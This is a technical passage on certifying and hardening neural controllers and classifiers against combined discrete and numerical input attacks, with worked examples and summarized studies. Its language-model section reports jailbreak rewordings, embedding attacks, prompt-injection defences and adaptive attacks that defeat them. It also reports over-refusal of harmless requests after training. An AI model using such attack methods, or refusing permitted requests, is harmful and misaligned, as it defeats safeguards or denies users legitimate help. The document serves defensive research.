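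The earlier ReLU example has the margin 1 − 6 × max(0, x + 0.6c − 0.7), with true values x = 0 and c = 0. With ε = 0.1, the unit's input lies between −0.8 and −0.6 when c = 0, and between −0.2 and 0 when c is flipped to 1. The unit outputs zero in both cases, so the margin is always 1 and the state is safe within the budget (1, 0.1). With ε = 0.3, the proof fails because of the joint failure found earlier. In larger networks, the straight lines make the calculated ranges wider than the true ones, so a proof can also fail for a safe controller. The verifier must then split the region into smaller parts or use an exact method such as mixed-integer programming.

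The number of proofs depends on the discrete inputs:

| Discrete inputs | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisory | 5 | – | – |
| ACAS Xu advisory and vertical time | 13 | 45 | – |
| Ten yes-or-no flags | 11 | 56 | 176 |
| Ten words with 20 replacements each | 201 | 18,201 | 978,201 |

At one minute per proof, checking the 56 combinations of flags takes less than an hour for each state. Checking the 18,201 instructions takes almost 13 days, and checking the 978,201 takes nearly two years, although the proofs are independent and can run in parallel. Case-by-case verification is practical for small networks with a few flags, but not for most written instructions.

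If a single network receives the flag c as an input, a verifier can also let c take any value between 0 and 1 and cover all cases in one calculation. The proof can then fail because of values that never occur. For example, the margin |2c − 1| − 0.5 is 0.5 when c is 0 or 1, but −0.5 when c is 0.5.

### Averaging over random noise

A vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters, far too many for a verifier that works through every unit. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model. It creates a new, smoothed controller that adds random noise to each of many copies of the observation, runs the original controller on them and takes a vote. A small change to the observation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so its effect on the vote is limited.

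Let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on each numerical input and p the share of noisy copies on which the controller acts safely. Let h be the share that it must stay above, which is one half in a majority vote. The smoothed controller remains safe under every numerical shift shorter than

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(h)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and h = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × (1.645 − 0), or about 0.82.

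The worst case behind this formula is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. If 5 percent of the noisy copies fall beyond the boundary, it lies 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.82, from the observation. A shift of that length moves the observation onto the boundary, and the vote is tied.

The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole shift. If five inputs can each move by up to ε, the length is at most ε√5, so a radius of 0.82 covers an L∞ limit of 0.37. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers only 0.002 per pixel value, or about half a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

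The tester has to estimate p from a sample and use a lower confidence bound. If the controller acts safely on 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies, the bound at 99 percent confidence is about 94.5 percent, and the radius falls to 0.80. At that confidence level, about one in a hundred certificates could be wrong.

### Noise on both kinds of input

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), Delattre, Wu and colleagues add noise to both kinds of input at once. They change each discrete input to another value, chosen at random, with probability β, and independently add Gaussian noise to each numerical input.

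Their analysis uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a noisy copy is after the adversary's change than before it. Because the noise sources are independent, the joint ratio is the product of the ratio for the discrete part z₁ and the ratio for the numerical part z₂:

γ(z₁, z₂) = γ₁(z₁) × γ₂(z₂).

The certificate has to hold for every controller with the measured share p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst such controller acts safely where the ratio is below some threshold t and unsafely where it is above, so its mistakes fall on the copies that the adversary's change makes more common.

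Delattre and colleagues show with two symbols, a and b, why separate certificates do not combine. The ratio is 1 for a and a large number M for b. With σ = 1, a numerical shift of length r and z₂ measured from the true value, the logarithm of the joint ratio is

log γ₁(z₁) + r z₂ − r²/2.

The worst controller therefore becomes unsafe at a value of z₂ that is (log M)/r lower when it reads b than when it reads a. Two separate thresholds, one for the symbol and one for the number, cannot describe this region, because they give the same numerical cutoff for every symbol they accept. The argument only needs the two ratios to differ, but the exact ratios in this example require at least one other symbol, because if a and b were the only symbols and a were equally probable before and after the change, b would be too.

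The following example shows what can go wrong for a controller with one flag and one numerical input. Noise flips the flag with probability 0.3, so the ratio is 3/7 for the correct value and 7/3 for the flipped one. The numerical noise has σ = 0.5. When the controller reads the correct flag, it acts safely if the noisy number is at most 1.09 above the true number. When it reads the flipped flag, the limit is 0.56.

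| Change | Noisy copies with a safe action | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | safe |
| False flag | 90% | safe |
| Number 0.8 too high | 60% | safe |
| Both | 44% | unsafe |

Both separate certificates succeed. The numerical certificate has a radius of 0.82, which covers the shift of 0.8. The discrete certificate guarantees that any controller with p = 0.95 still acts safely on at least 88 percent of copies after a flag change. Yet the smoothed controller has a joint failure in the stronger sense. The hybrid certificate correctly does not cover this combination, since with a false flag it covers numerical shifts only up to about 0.7.

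### The theorem and the algorithm

Let c be the true discrete inputs and c′ the false ones. For a numerical shift of length r, the share of noisy copies with a ratio below t, before the change, is

F(t) = Σ p(z₁ | c) Φ(r/2σ + (σ/r)(log t − log γ₁(z₁))),

where the sum runs over all possible noisy values z₁ of the discrete inputs. The theorem states that exactly one t makes F(t) equal to p. With this t, the worst controller acts safely after the change on a share

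V = Σ p(z₁ | c′) Φ(−r/2σ + (σ/r)(log t − log γ₁(z₁))).

V never rises as r grows, so the tester needs to check only the largest permitted shift, r = ε. In the example with the flag, t is 3.87 and V is 44 percent.

Gaussian noise on the numerical inputs also simplifies the calculation, because it prevents ties between ratios and so makes F continuous. With discrete inputs alone, many noisy copies can have the same ratio, so F rises in steps and may jump over p. The worst case then includes only some of the copies that share a ratio.

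The algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the model on noisy copies of the true input and calculate a lower confidence bound on p.
2. List the permitted discrete changes.
3. For each one, find t by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
4. Calculate V.
5. Take the lowest V over all the discrete changes.
6. Issue the certificate if this value is above h.

Step 2 resembles case-by-case verification, but the cases are often identical. If the noise replaces each word with any other word with equal probability, V depends only on how many words the adversary changes. One calculation then covers all 18,201 instructions with at most two changed words.

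With a large vocabulary, however, the noise almost never produces the adversary's own words, so the share that remains provable after d changes is at most about β^d. At β = 0.25, this is 25 percent for one changed word, so a majority vote can never be certified against even that change. With the five ACAS Xu advisories, the noise produces the adversary's choice more often. At the same β, the method can certify against one false advisory with no numerical error if the controller acts safely on more than about 96 percent of noisy copies. With only five cases and small networks, though, direct verification is better because it leaves the controller unchanged.

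### Results on tables and on pairs of text and images

Delattre and colleagues first tested the method on Adult, a dataset of census records with numerical and categorical features. A linear classifier predicted income, and the adversary could change up to d categories and shift the standardised numbers by a total length of ε. With d = 0, the method certified over 30 percent of the records at ε = 1.9, but with d = 2 it certified none beyond ε = 0.75.

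The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies a text and an image as safe or unsafe. From a collection of hateful memes, Delattre and colleagues selected 400 pairs in which the text and the image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The adversary tried to get a pair classified as safe by appending up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the text and adding a perturbation of length up to ε to the image. A joint failure would be a pair that passes as safe only when the adversary alters both the text and the image. The unaltered pairs are not joint failures, because the model classifies them correctly as unsafe.

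At d = 3 and ε = 0.5, the certified share was 38 percent with image noise of σ = 0.5 and 36 percent with σ = 1. From d = 5, almost nothing was certifiable, even with hardly any image change. On a subset of 100 pairs, the average budgets were:

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one token) | 3.07 |

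Protecting against both changes thus had only a small disadvantage compared with protecting against one. But the subset contains only pairs for which at least one method certified something, so the averages would be lower across all 400 pairs.

The low threshold explains much of the method's success. The filter flags a pair if more than 0.0046 percent of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, this threshold raises the image radius to 5.56, from 1.64 with a majority vote. It also limits the text budget to seven tokens, because 0.25⁷ is just above the threshold and 0.25⁸ is below it. This matches the largest budget at which the method certified any pair. A filter this strict may also flag many harmless pairs, but the published results do not include a false-alarm rate.

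As the text noise β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the mean text budget grew from 2.3 to 4 tokens, while the share of pairs certified fell from 82 to 59 percent. These shares are all multiples of 1/17, so the sample may have been as small as 17 pairs.

Appended tokens are also an easy case. When the adversary could replace words in the original text, the average certified budget fell to 0.33 words, so most pairs had no guarantee against even one replacement. In one pair, an image has the caption "Look how many people love you", and changing "love" to "hate" can change the decision. Similarly, replacing "left" with "right" in a robot's instruction changes what the robot should do. Adding noise to the whole text also lowers accuracy more. At β = 0.25, the smoothed filter's accuracy was 91 to 95 percent when the noise affected only appended tokens and about a third when it affected the whole text.

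Delattre and colleagues also tried the method on MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 samples. Only 7.5 percent of the samples had inputs that were unsafe in combination but not separately. For these, the certified budgets averaged 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37, similar to the main results.

An attack that alternated between text and image changes never broke a certificate. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, which depends on the theorem. Each of the attack's estimates used only 1,000 noisy copies, too few to tell whether the unsafe share had fallen below one in 22,000.

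### Why deleting parts of the input certified nothing

MMCert, a method from 2024, also certifies models with several kinds of input. It keeps a random part of each input, such as half the words and half the patches of an image, instead of adding noise, and takes a vote over many such samples. An adversary who changes a few words or patches affects only the samples that contain them. The guarantee covers changes to a limited number of elements, so it doesn't cover small shifts in every pixel.

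Delattre and colleagues tested a version of MMCert on about 100 pairs that the filter classified as unsafe when it saw them complete. It certified none at any reduced share:

| Share kept | Samples classified as unsafe | Certified pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0 |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0 |

Keeping the whole image but only 20 percent of the text also certified nothing, as did keeping all the text but only 20 percent of the image. When a text and an image are unsafe only in combination, the danger depends on particular words and image patches. If it depends on two words and two patches, keeping half of each preserves all four in only one sample out of 16.

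The thresholds in this comparison were probably unequal. The average unsafe share, 12 percent, is far above the main experiment's threshold of 0.0046 percent, so the zeros make sense only with a higher threshold, perhaps a majority vote. A lower threshold still would not have helped the average pair. When the method keeps half the words, a changed word appears in half the samples and can lower the unsafe share by up to 50 percentage points, far more than the average share of 12 percent. The same holds in the other three rows. MMCert works better when the evidence is spread over many words or patches, any one of which would be enough.

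### What changes when the model is a controller

All of these hybrid results come from classifiers. To apply the method to a controller, the tester counts a noisy copy as a success if the controller's action is safe in the true state. The very low threshold is rarely practical for controllers. A safety filter can err on the side of flagging, but a car that brakes whenever one noisy copy in 22,000 produces a braking command would brake so often that it could hardly drive.

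The tester also has to certify the voting rule that the controller will use, for example by comparing the votes for the chosen action with the votes for the most common unsafe one. If three safe actions each receive 20 percent of the votes and one unsafe action receives 40 percent, the controller acts safely on 60 percent of the copies, but the most common action is unsafe.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed controller, so the system has to run that version, with its noise and voting. A full hybrid certificate for LLaVA-Guard took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. At the image-only speed, a vote over 100 copies would take about 1.6 seconds, which is too long for most robots.

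Everett and colleagues described three further differences between certifying a controller and certifying a classifier. A controller must act even when its decision is sensitive to error, so a warning is not enough. Several actions may be acceptable, and some mistakes are much worse than others. Each action also affects later observations.

Their method, CARRL, addresses the first two differences by changing the decision rule. A network estimates each action's value, which is the total future reward. For every action, CARRL calculates a lower bound on this value over all true states that could have produced the observation, then picks the action with the highest lower bound. If "left" has an estimated value of 10 that could be as low as 2, and "right" has a value of 7 that could be as low as 5, CARRL goes right, whereas an ordinary controller would go left.

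CARRL allows a separate error limit for each numerical input but does not cover false flags. An extension would take each action's lowest bound over all permitted flags. If the bounds under the other flag were 4 for "left" and 1 for "right", the overall bounds would be 2 and 1, and the controller would go left after all.

CARRL made controllers more robust to altered observations in tests on avoiding pedestrians, balancing a pole and playing the video game Pong. But its bounds apply to the network's own estimates of future reward. If the network wrongly rates a collision course highly, the vehicle can crash even though the certificate holds.

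Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, connected a certified classifier to a conventional steering controller. The classifier looks at a camera image and reports the weather or road surface, which determines the assumed grip of the tyres and the top speed. Not every mistake is dangerous. Taking a sunny road for a snowy one only slows the car down, while the reverse could make it skid. The certificate therefore allows any label that is at least as cautious as the true one. Its radius is

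R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

where p_a is the share of noisy copies with the predicted label and p_b the largest share for any label outside the permitted set.

On images from the CARLA driving simulator, an attack raised a measure of the car's instability from 0 to 200. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 reduced it to 6.36, with an average certified radius of 0.61. The attack probably exceeded this radius, in which case the remaining instability doesn't contradict the certificate. In a second version, the model estimated the grip directly and passed a range of possible values to the controller. Under attack, instability stayed at zero and the car drove at almost the same speed as without the attack. These tests changed only the image, although in the first version a numerical change could produce a false discrete label inside the system.

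### Proofs for runs of any length

Certifying one decision leaves open whether a series of decisions is safe. The search for the least harmful noise described earlier covers whole runs, but only up to a chosen length. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method called VerSAILLE that has no such limit, though it assumes perfect sensors and exact arithmetic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, added bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation, which is the physical execution of an action. The extended method works as follows:

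1. Write down how the system moves and which actions are allowed in each state. This set of allowed actions is the control envelope.
2. Find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and stays true after every allowed action. Prove this with a theorem prover.
3. Describe the permitted errors: changes to the state before the network reads it, and changes to the action afterwards.
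4. Use a network verifier to prove that, in every state that meets the invariant and under every permitted error, the resulting action is in the envelope.

If each step preserves the invariant, so does any number of steps.

Before step 4, the tester should check that the envelope can tolerate the errors. Teuber and colleagues treat this check as a game in which one player chooses actions and the other chooses errors. In their simplest example, a robot drives towards a wall and may pick a new speed once per second. If the robot can only stand still or move forward, it must choose a speed of exactly zero when it touches the wall, and the slightest error causes a collision. No controller can pass with this envelope, so the robot must be allowed to reverse.

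Teuber and colleagues proved that one robot controller stays safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance to a wall and the speed. The controller sets the speed to 9.5 − 1/(0.01(p + 10)), where p is the distance to the wall, so at the wall the robot reverses at a speed of 0.5. If the sensor reports a distance of 0.25 instead of zero, the reverse speed drops to about 0.256. If the motor then adds 0.25 in the forward direction, the robot still backs away, at about 0.006. Each error alone uses only about half of the safety margin at the wall, but together they use almost all of it. Separate proofs for the sensor and the motor would not have shown how close the combination comes to a collision.

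They also applied the method to networks for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a suitable distance behind the one in front, and for VCAS, which issues instructions to climb or descend so that aircraft avoid collisions. The error bound applies to the network's output, which is an acceleration in the first row and a score for each available action in the others.

| Network | Error bound | Proof without errors | Proof with errors |
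|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Cruise control, three accelerations | 0.01 | 59 seconds | 1 minute |
| VCAS after "do not climb" | 25⁻³ (about 0.00006) | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| VCAS after "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes |

The original envelope for cruise control failed the check because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate, so Teuber and colleagues revised it before verifying the network. For networks that choose among separate actions, a tiny error near a decision boundary can change which action is chosen. The proof still holds as long as every action that could result is safe there.

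These case studies cover errors in computation and actuation, but only the robot example includes sensing errors. The bounds for VCAS are so small that they mainly account for rounding inside the processor. The proofs also depend on the model of how the car or aircraft moves. A controller that fails a check may still be safe, because the state that caused the failure may never occur in a real run.

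The VCAS results also illustrate case-by-case verification, since the current advisory selects the network. Teuber and colleagues proved that two of the networks are safe, but the full set is not. A false advisory could select one of the networks that has not been proved safe.

The method could include changes to the stored advisory, since it accepts any error that a short program without loops can describe. The program would replace the advisory before the network reads it and restore the true one afterwards. The verifier would then have to prove that every network a false advisory can select is also safe in states where a different network should run. To limit the number of false advisories in a run, the model would need a counter in its state. If the model also allowed a sensor error at each step, a proof would rule out joint failures over runs of any length. None of the three case studies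 attempted such a proof.

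## Reducing joint failures

A team that has found joint failures can correct the inputs, retrain the controller or add a layer that overrides unsafe actions. Correcting the inputs is the best first step because it takes little effort and often requires no retraining. Hysteresis and smoothing, described earlier, are also options, but hysteresis adds a stored choice that can itself be false, and smoothing requires many evaluations per decision.

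Most published evidence concerns retraining and comes from image classifiers, language models and simulated robots. None of these studies counted joint failures in a controller, so a team has to test any remedy on its own system.

### Checking the inputs against each other

Many systems check each input separately, for example by rejecting a flag with an unknown value or a distance that changes too fast. The input changes that cause a joint failure can pass these checks because each one looks normal alone. A check that tolerates errors up to ε lets through every numerical change within the budget.

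In linear example A, separate tests miss a joint failure. Numerical changes of up to ε = 0.3 leave a margin of 0.55 on their own. A false flag reduces the margin to 0.4, and numerical changes can then remove up to 1.5ε, or 0.45. A better sensor with an error below 0.267 would prevent the joint failure, but testing numerical changes alone would not show that one is needed.

A cross-check compares a discrete input with numbers that should agree with it. In the earlier example of a car that reads its road type and speed, "motorway" is a valid flag and 12 metres per second is a valid speed, but the combination is suspicious. The check would catch a false motorway flag in town unless the reported speed were also false and matched the flag. The comparison should therefore use a source that the same fault or attacker cannot reach, such as a separate speed sensor.

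For ACAS Xu, the most direct check is to compare the previous-advisory input with a protected record of the advisory the system issued. Without such a record, the system could compare the input with the aircraft's actual turn. Suppose each heading reading can be off by 2 degrees, so a measured change in heading can be off by 4. Weak left and weak right turns differ by 3 degrees per second, so telling them apart takes three seconds. Weak and strong turns in the same direction differ by only 1.5 degrees per second, which takes six seconds. The system makes a new decision every second, so this check may come too late.

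The system also needs a safe response when the inputs disagree. It could choose an action that is safe under every advisory that might be the true one, if such an action exists. The main drawback is false alarms. At one decision per second, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 decisions means about nine false alarms a day.

A new joint search should leave out observations that the cross-check rejects. The number of joint failures may then rise even though the system is safer. For example, if a false motorway flag used to cause a failure alone but now does so only with a matching false speed, that failure now counts as joint.

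### Removing inputs the controller does not need

Some inputs add little to normal performance but give faults and attackers another way to affect the controller. A team can retrain the controller without such an input and compare the two versions in ordinary runs. Removing four of ten yes-or-no flags cuts the number of discrete combinations at d = 2 from 56 to 22, which reduces the work needed for both tests and certificates.

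An input removed from the controller can still be useful in a cross-check, where it cannot directly change the controller's action. The previous advisory in ACAS Xu is a poor candidate for removal because it helps prevent reversals. For inputs like this, it is better to protect the stored value.

### Training on combined changes

Adversarial training exposes the controller to harmful observations and teaches it to act safely on them. If the safe action in each state is known, the training loop is:

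1. Take a batch of states, each with its safe action.
2. Search the budget (d, ε) around each state for the observation on which the current controller does worst.
3. Adjust the network to choose the safe action on these observations, usually along with some unaltered ones.
4. Repeat with new states and a new search, because the old attacks may no longer work.

In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average over states of

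max over (c′, x′) within (d, ε) of loss(θ; c′, x′, a),

where a is the safe action in the true state. For ACAS Xu, ten gradient steps under each of the five possible advisories take 50 gradient calculations per state, compared with one in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, where the safe action is often unknown, a second policy can learn to choose the attacks while the controller learns to withstand them.

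Training on changes to flags alone and to numbers alone covers the observations (c′, x) and (c, x′), but not (c′, x′). In a state with a joint failure of the stronger kind, neither single-change search finds an unsafe action, so the training has no failure to correct. It may still help by raising the margins in general. In example A, an increase of slightly more than 0.05 would be enough, but the training is not specifically designed to produce it.

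### Results for image classifiers and simulated robots

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of combined training that used only numerical changes to images. The researchers changed hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another, and sometimes added pixel noise. Their attack optimised the size and order of the changes. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each of three versions of a classifier labelled correctly.

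| Training | Unaltered | Five changes | Five changes and pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixel noise only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Combined changes | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Training on pixel noise alone halved the accuracy under the other five changes, so protection against one kind of change can weaken protection against another. Combined training did much better, but the classifier still failed on more than three quarters of the images under the full attack. Because training from scratch was unstable, combined training started from a network that already resisted pixel noise. It took 28 hours on eight graphics processors. Hsiung and colleagues needed about three days on 64 processors for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

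For controllers, the closest experiment combined attacks on observations with attacks on actions. *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Erdem and Üre, 2025) trained policies in simulation to swing up a pendulum, spin an object with a finger and make a two-legged "cheetah" run. The adversary scaled the observed values and added an error to the policy's action. Both changes were numerical, and the second altered an output, so the experiment did not test false flags combined with changes to numerical inputs.

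A simple adversary that could alter both observations and actions mostly attacked the observations. In the new method, ASA-PPO, the adversary's network first chooses the change to the observation, then uses that change to choose the change to the action. The table gives the mean reward under this attack, which balances the two kinds of change.

| Policy's training | Pendulum | Finger | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
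| Attacks on actions only | 793 | 17 | 880 |
| Attacks on observations only | 441 | 12 | 720 |
| Balanced attacks on both (ASA-PPO) | 922 | 798 | 915 |

An ordinary policy earned 933, 931 and 919 without an attack. On the finger task, the two policies with single-type training lost almost all of their reward, while ASA-PPO kept most of it. However, Erdem and Üre reported results for ASA-PPO only against its own kind of mixed attacker. The policy trained with the simple mixed attacker also faced only that attacker in the mixed tests. The results therefore do not show how well either policy withstands an unfamiliar mixed attack.

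Training could also become unbalanced between flags and numbers. If a false flag alone causes a failure, the adversary can succeed without learning a useful numerical change, and the controller gets little practice with combinations. A team can avoid this by reserving part of each batch for states in which neither change causes a failure on its own.

### Discrete and continuous attacks on language models

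Two studies of language models combine discrete and continuous changes during training. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. A continuous attack shifts these numbers, usually to values that match no real word. This takes much less computation than searching over text, but an attacker who can only type cannot produce the shifted values.

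In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests. Their method rewords a request persuasively, then shifts the embeddings of the reworded text. They compared it with DualAT, which trains on rewordings and embedding shifts separately. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests that led to a harmful answer in at least one of seven text-based tests.

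| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100 | 90 |
| Embedding shifts only | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| Rewordings only | 77.5 | 70 |
| Both, separately (DualAT) | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 15 | 25 |

Training on both kinds of attack, even separately, produced most of the improvement. Combining the attacks prevented another three failures out of 40 for Zephyr and five for Llama, but the sample is so small that this is only weak evidence that combining them helps. The tests changed only the text, so they did not measure robustness to simultaneous changes to text and numerical inputs.

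Two details of the training also matter for controllers. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, Llama's failure rate rose from 25 to 52.5 percent, which supports searching for new attacks as the network changes. A high share of combined attacks could weaken the model against plain harmful requests, so by default they applied embedding shifts to reworded requests half the time and to plain ones the other half.

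MixAT also made the models refuse too many harmless requests. The Llama model complied with 98 percent of a set of such requests before the training and 40 percent afterwards. The training cost only about 11 dollars for Zephyr. Adding a small share of optimised meaningless text reduced the failure rate further, to 7.5 percent for Zephyr, but raised the cost to about 80 dollars.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used continuous attacks to train a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. The researchers inserted ten adjustable embeddings into the hidden instruction, in three arrangements, and optimised them for five or ten steps. None of the six versions did better than training on fixed text attacks alone. Fixed attacks in the test succeeded 1.8 percent of the time after text-only training and 2.2 to 7.0 percent of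 the time after continuous training. One version also scored 25.9 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 46.7 percent for text-only training.

The two studies are compatible. MixAT trains a model to refuse a malicious user, while SecPO trains it to serve an honest user despite malicious text in its data. MixAT's continuous attacks shift the embeddings of an existing request, whereas those in the SecPO trials added new embeddings. The SecPO trials also covered only one model and used only fixed attacks, which rarely succeeded even after text-only training. They did not test whether continuous training helps against an attacker who adapts to the model.

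Chen and colleagues' main method searches for harmful text during training, with 240 attempts per example. This reduced the average success rate of three adaptive attacks from 89.6 to 28.2 percent, and a new loss function lowered it further to 10.5 percent. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Training a model with eight billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

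In both studies, the continuous changes substituted for text that the search had not tried. For a vision-language-action model, pixel changes are part of the real threat, and the controller has to withstand them together with changed words. Neither study tested that combination, so a team using such training should include pixel changes directly.

### What robust training can cost a robot

The strongest evidence that adversarial training can harm a controller's performance comes from *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which tested a robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognised gestures that switch the robot on or off, and another turned laser distance readings into motor commands. The networks with ordinary training performed best in the real world, although certain adversarial patterns could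 make the robot crash. Networks trained for guaranteed robustness were immune to those patterns but drove significantly worse, and the robot's performance tended to decline further as the robustness requirement became stricter.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error affects a single input but not its neighbours, a conditional error affects a whole region, and a systematic error affects all inputs. Average accuracy may not show which kind a controller makes, which matters because a robot may recover from one bad command but not from a steady pull to one side.

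Lechner and colleagues proved that if training continues until the worst loss in the protected regions is at most δ, and the loss on ordinary training data is still at least δ, then the expected loss is no higher inside these regions than outside. This follows almost directly from those conditions and does not compare robust training with ordinary training. Under further assumptions, they argue that any errors robust training adds tend to lie near the edges of the protected regions. If so, protecting against changes to flags and numbers separately could be risky, because small combined changes lie just outside both regions.

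Korkmaz (2024) reported that reinforcement learning policies trained to resist adversarial changes did worse under natural changes, which no attacker has optimised. A lower failure rate in an adversarial search may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to changes in lighting or weather.

Later results are mixed. In simulations by Erdem and Üre without an attack, ASA-PPO performed almost as well as ordinary training on two tasks and about 5 percent worse on a third. They also changed the simulated mass and damping to between a quarter and twice their normal values. Policies trained on mixed attacks coped with mild changes, but at the extremes their performance declined more sharply than that of policies trained on one kind of attack. The simulated tasks have no cameras and far fewer inputs than a robot in a real room would have.

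A cautious team would begin with a small training budget and increase it only while normal driving remains acceptable. It would also repeat the training from several random starting points, since a single network may perform well by luck.

### A safety layer that overrides the controller

A shield checks each proposed action before the system carries it out and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Xiong and colleagues proposed shields as a defence for learned controllers in 2020. A shield can work without retraining the controller, but it needs a way to predict danger and a safe action to fall back on.

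A shield can help the earlier vehicle with a false memory, which is at y = 0.25. The obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5 and is 0.4 ahead, so the vehicle can move at most 0.4 sideways before reaching it. The false memory and a position reading of 0.15 make the controller steer right. A shield that reads the same position calculates that passing on the right requires moving 0.65 sideways, which is more than the vehicle can manage, so it steers left and the vehicle passes safely. The shield succeeds because it doesn't use the false memory and the position error is too small to change its choice of direction.

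If the distance to the obstacle also reads 0.7 instead of 0.4, the shield calculates that a movement of 0.65 is possible. It lets the controller steer right, and the vehicle crashes. A shield that reads the same corrupted inputs as the controller can therefore fail with it.

The shield can allow for input errors of known maximum size. If the position may be off by 0.1 and the distance by 0.3, it must check a true position of 0.25 and a true distance of 0.4, and it rejects the right turn. But the true position could be 0.05, from which passing on the left takes 0.45, more than the 0.4 available. The shield then can't guarantee that either side is safe, so it must intervene earlier or brake. Larger allowances mean more interventions in normal driving.

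A separate distance sensor is better protection if the same fault cannot affect both sensors. The team should attack the controller and the shield together by changing every input that either one reads. It should also count the shield's interventions in ordinary runs and check that the fallback action is safe each time.

### Testing the repaired system

A repair can move failures to other inputs, so replaying the old failures is only a quick first check. The full retest has five parts:

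1. Keep the safety rule, the budget (d, ε) and the original test states. Add new states that played no part in the repair.
2. Run new joint searches on the complete system, including its cross-checks and shield. Use at least as much computation as before, and include a search that doesn't rely on gradients.
3. Repeat both single-change tests at the same budget, also with new searches.
4. Run the failures through the full simulation to see whether the system recovers.
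5. Measure normal performance, false alarms and interventions with accurate inputs, then test natural changes such as different lighting or a heavier load.

The results from *SecPO* show why it matters to test defences with new searches as well as fixed attacks. On the smaller model, only 1.8 percent of fixed attacks succeeded against an earlier defence, but a search with up to 800 attempts per example succeeded in 89.1 percent of cases.

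The next table gives invented results for 1,000 states before and after two alternative repairs. Every state is safe with accurate inputs.

| Version | Single-change failure | Joint failure | No failure found | Normal runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80 | 820 | 97% |
| Retrained | 160 | 30 | 810 | 93% |
| Original with cross-check | 40 | 90 | 870 | 96% |

Retraining removed most of the joint failures but raised the total number of failures from 180 to 190 and made normal runs worse. The cross-check left more joint failures than retraining did, but it reduced the total to 130 and made normal runs only slightly worse.

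Small improvements can also result from chance in which states were sampled. Suppose a repair fixes 30 independently sampled states and breaks 20 others. If the repair were equally likely to fix or break a state, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The team would need to test more states before claiming an improvement.
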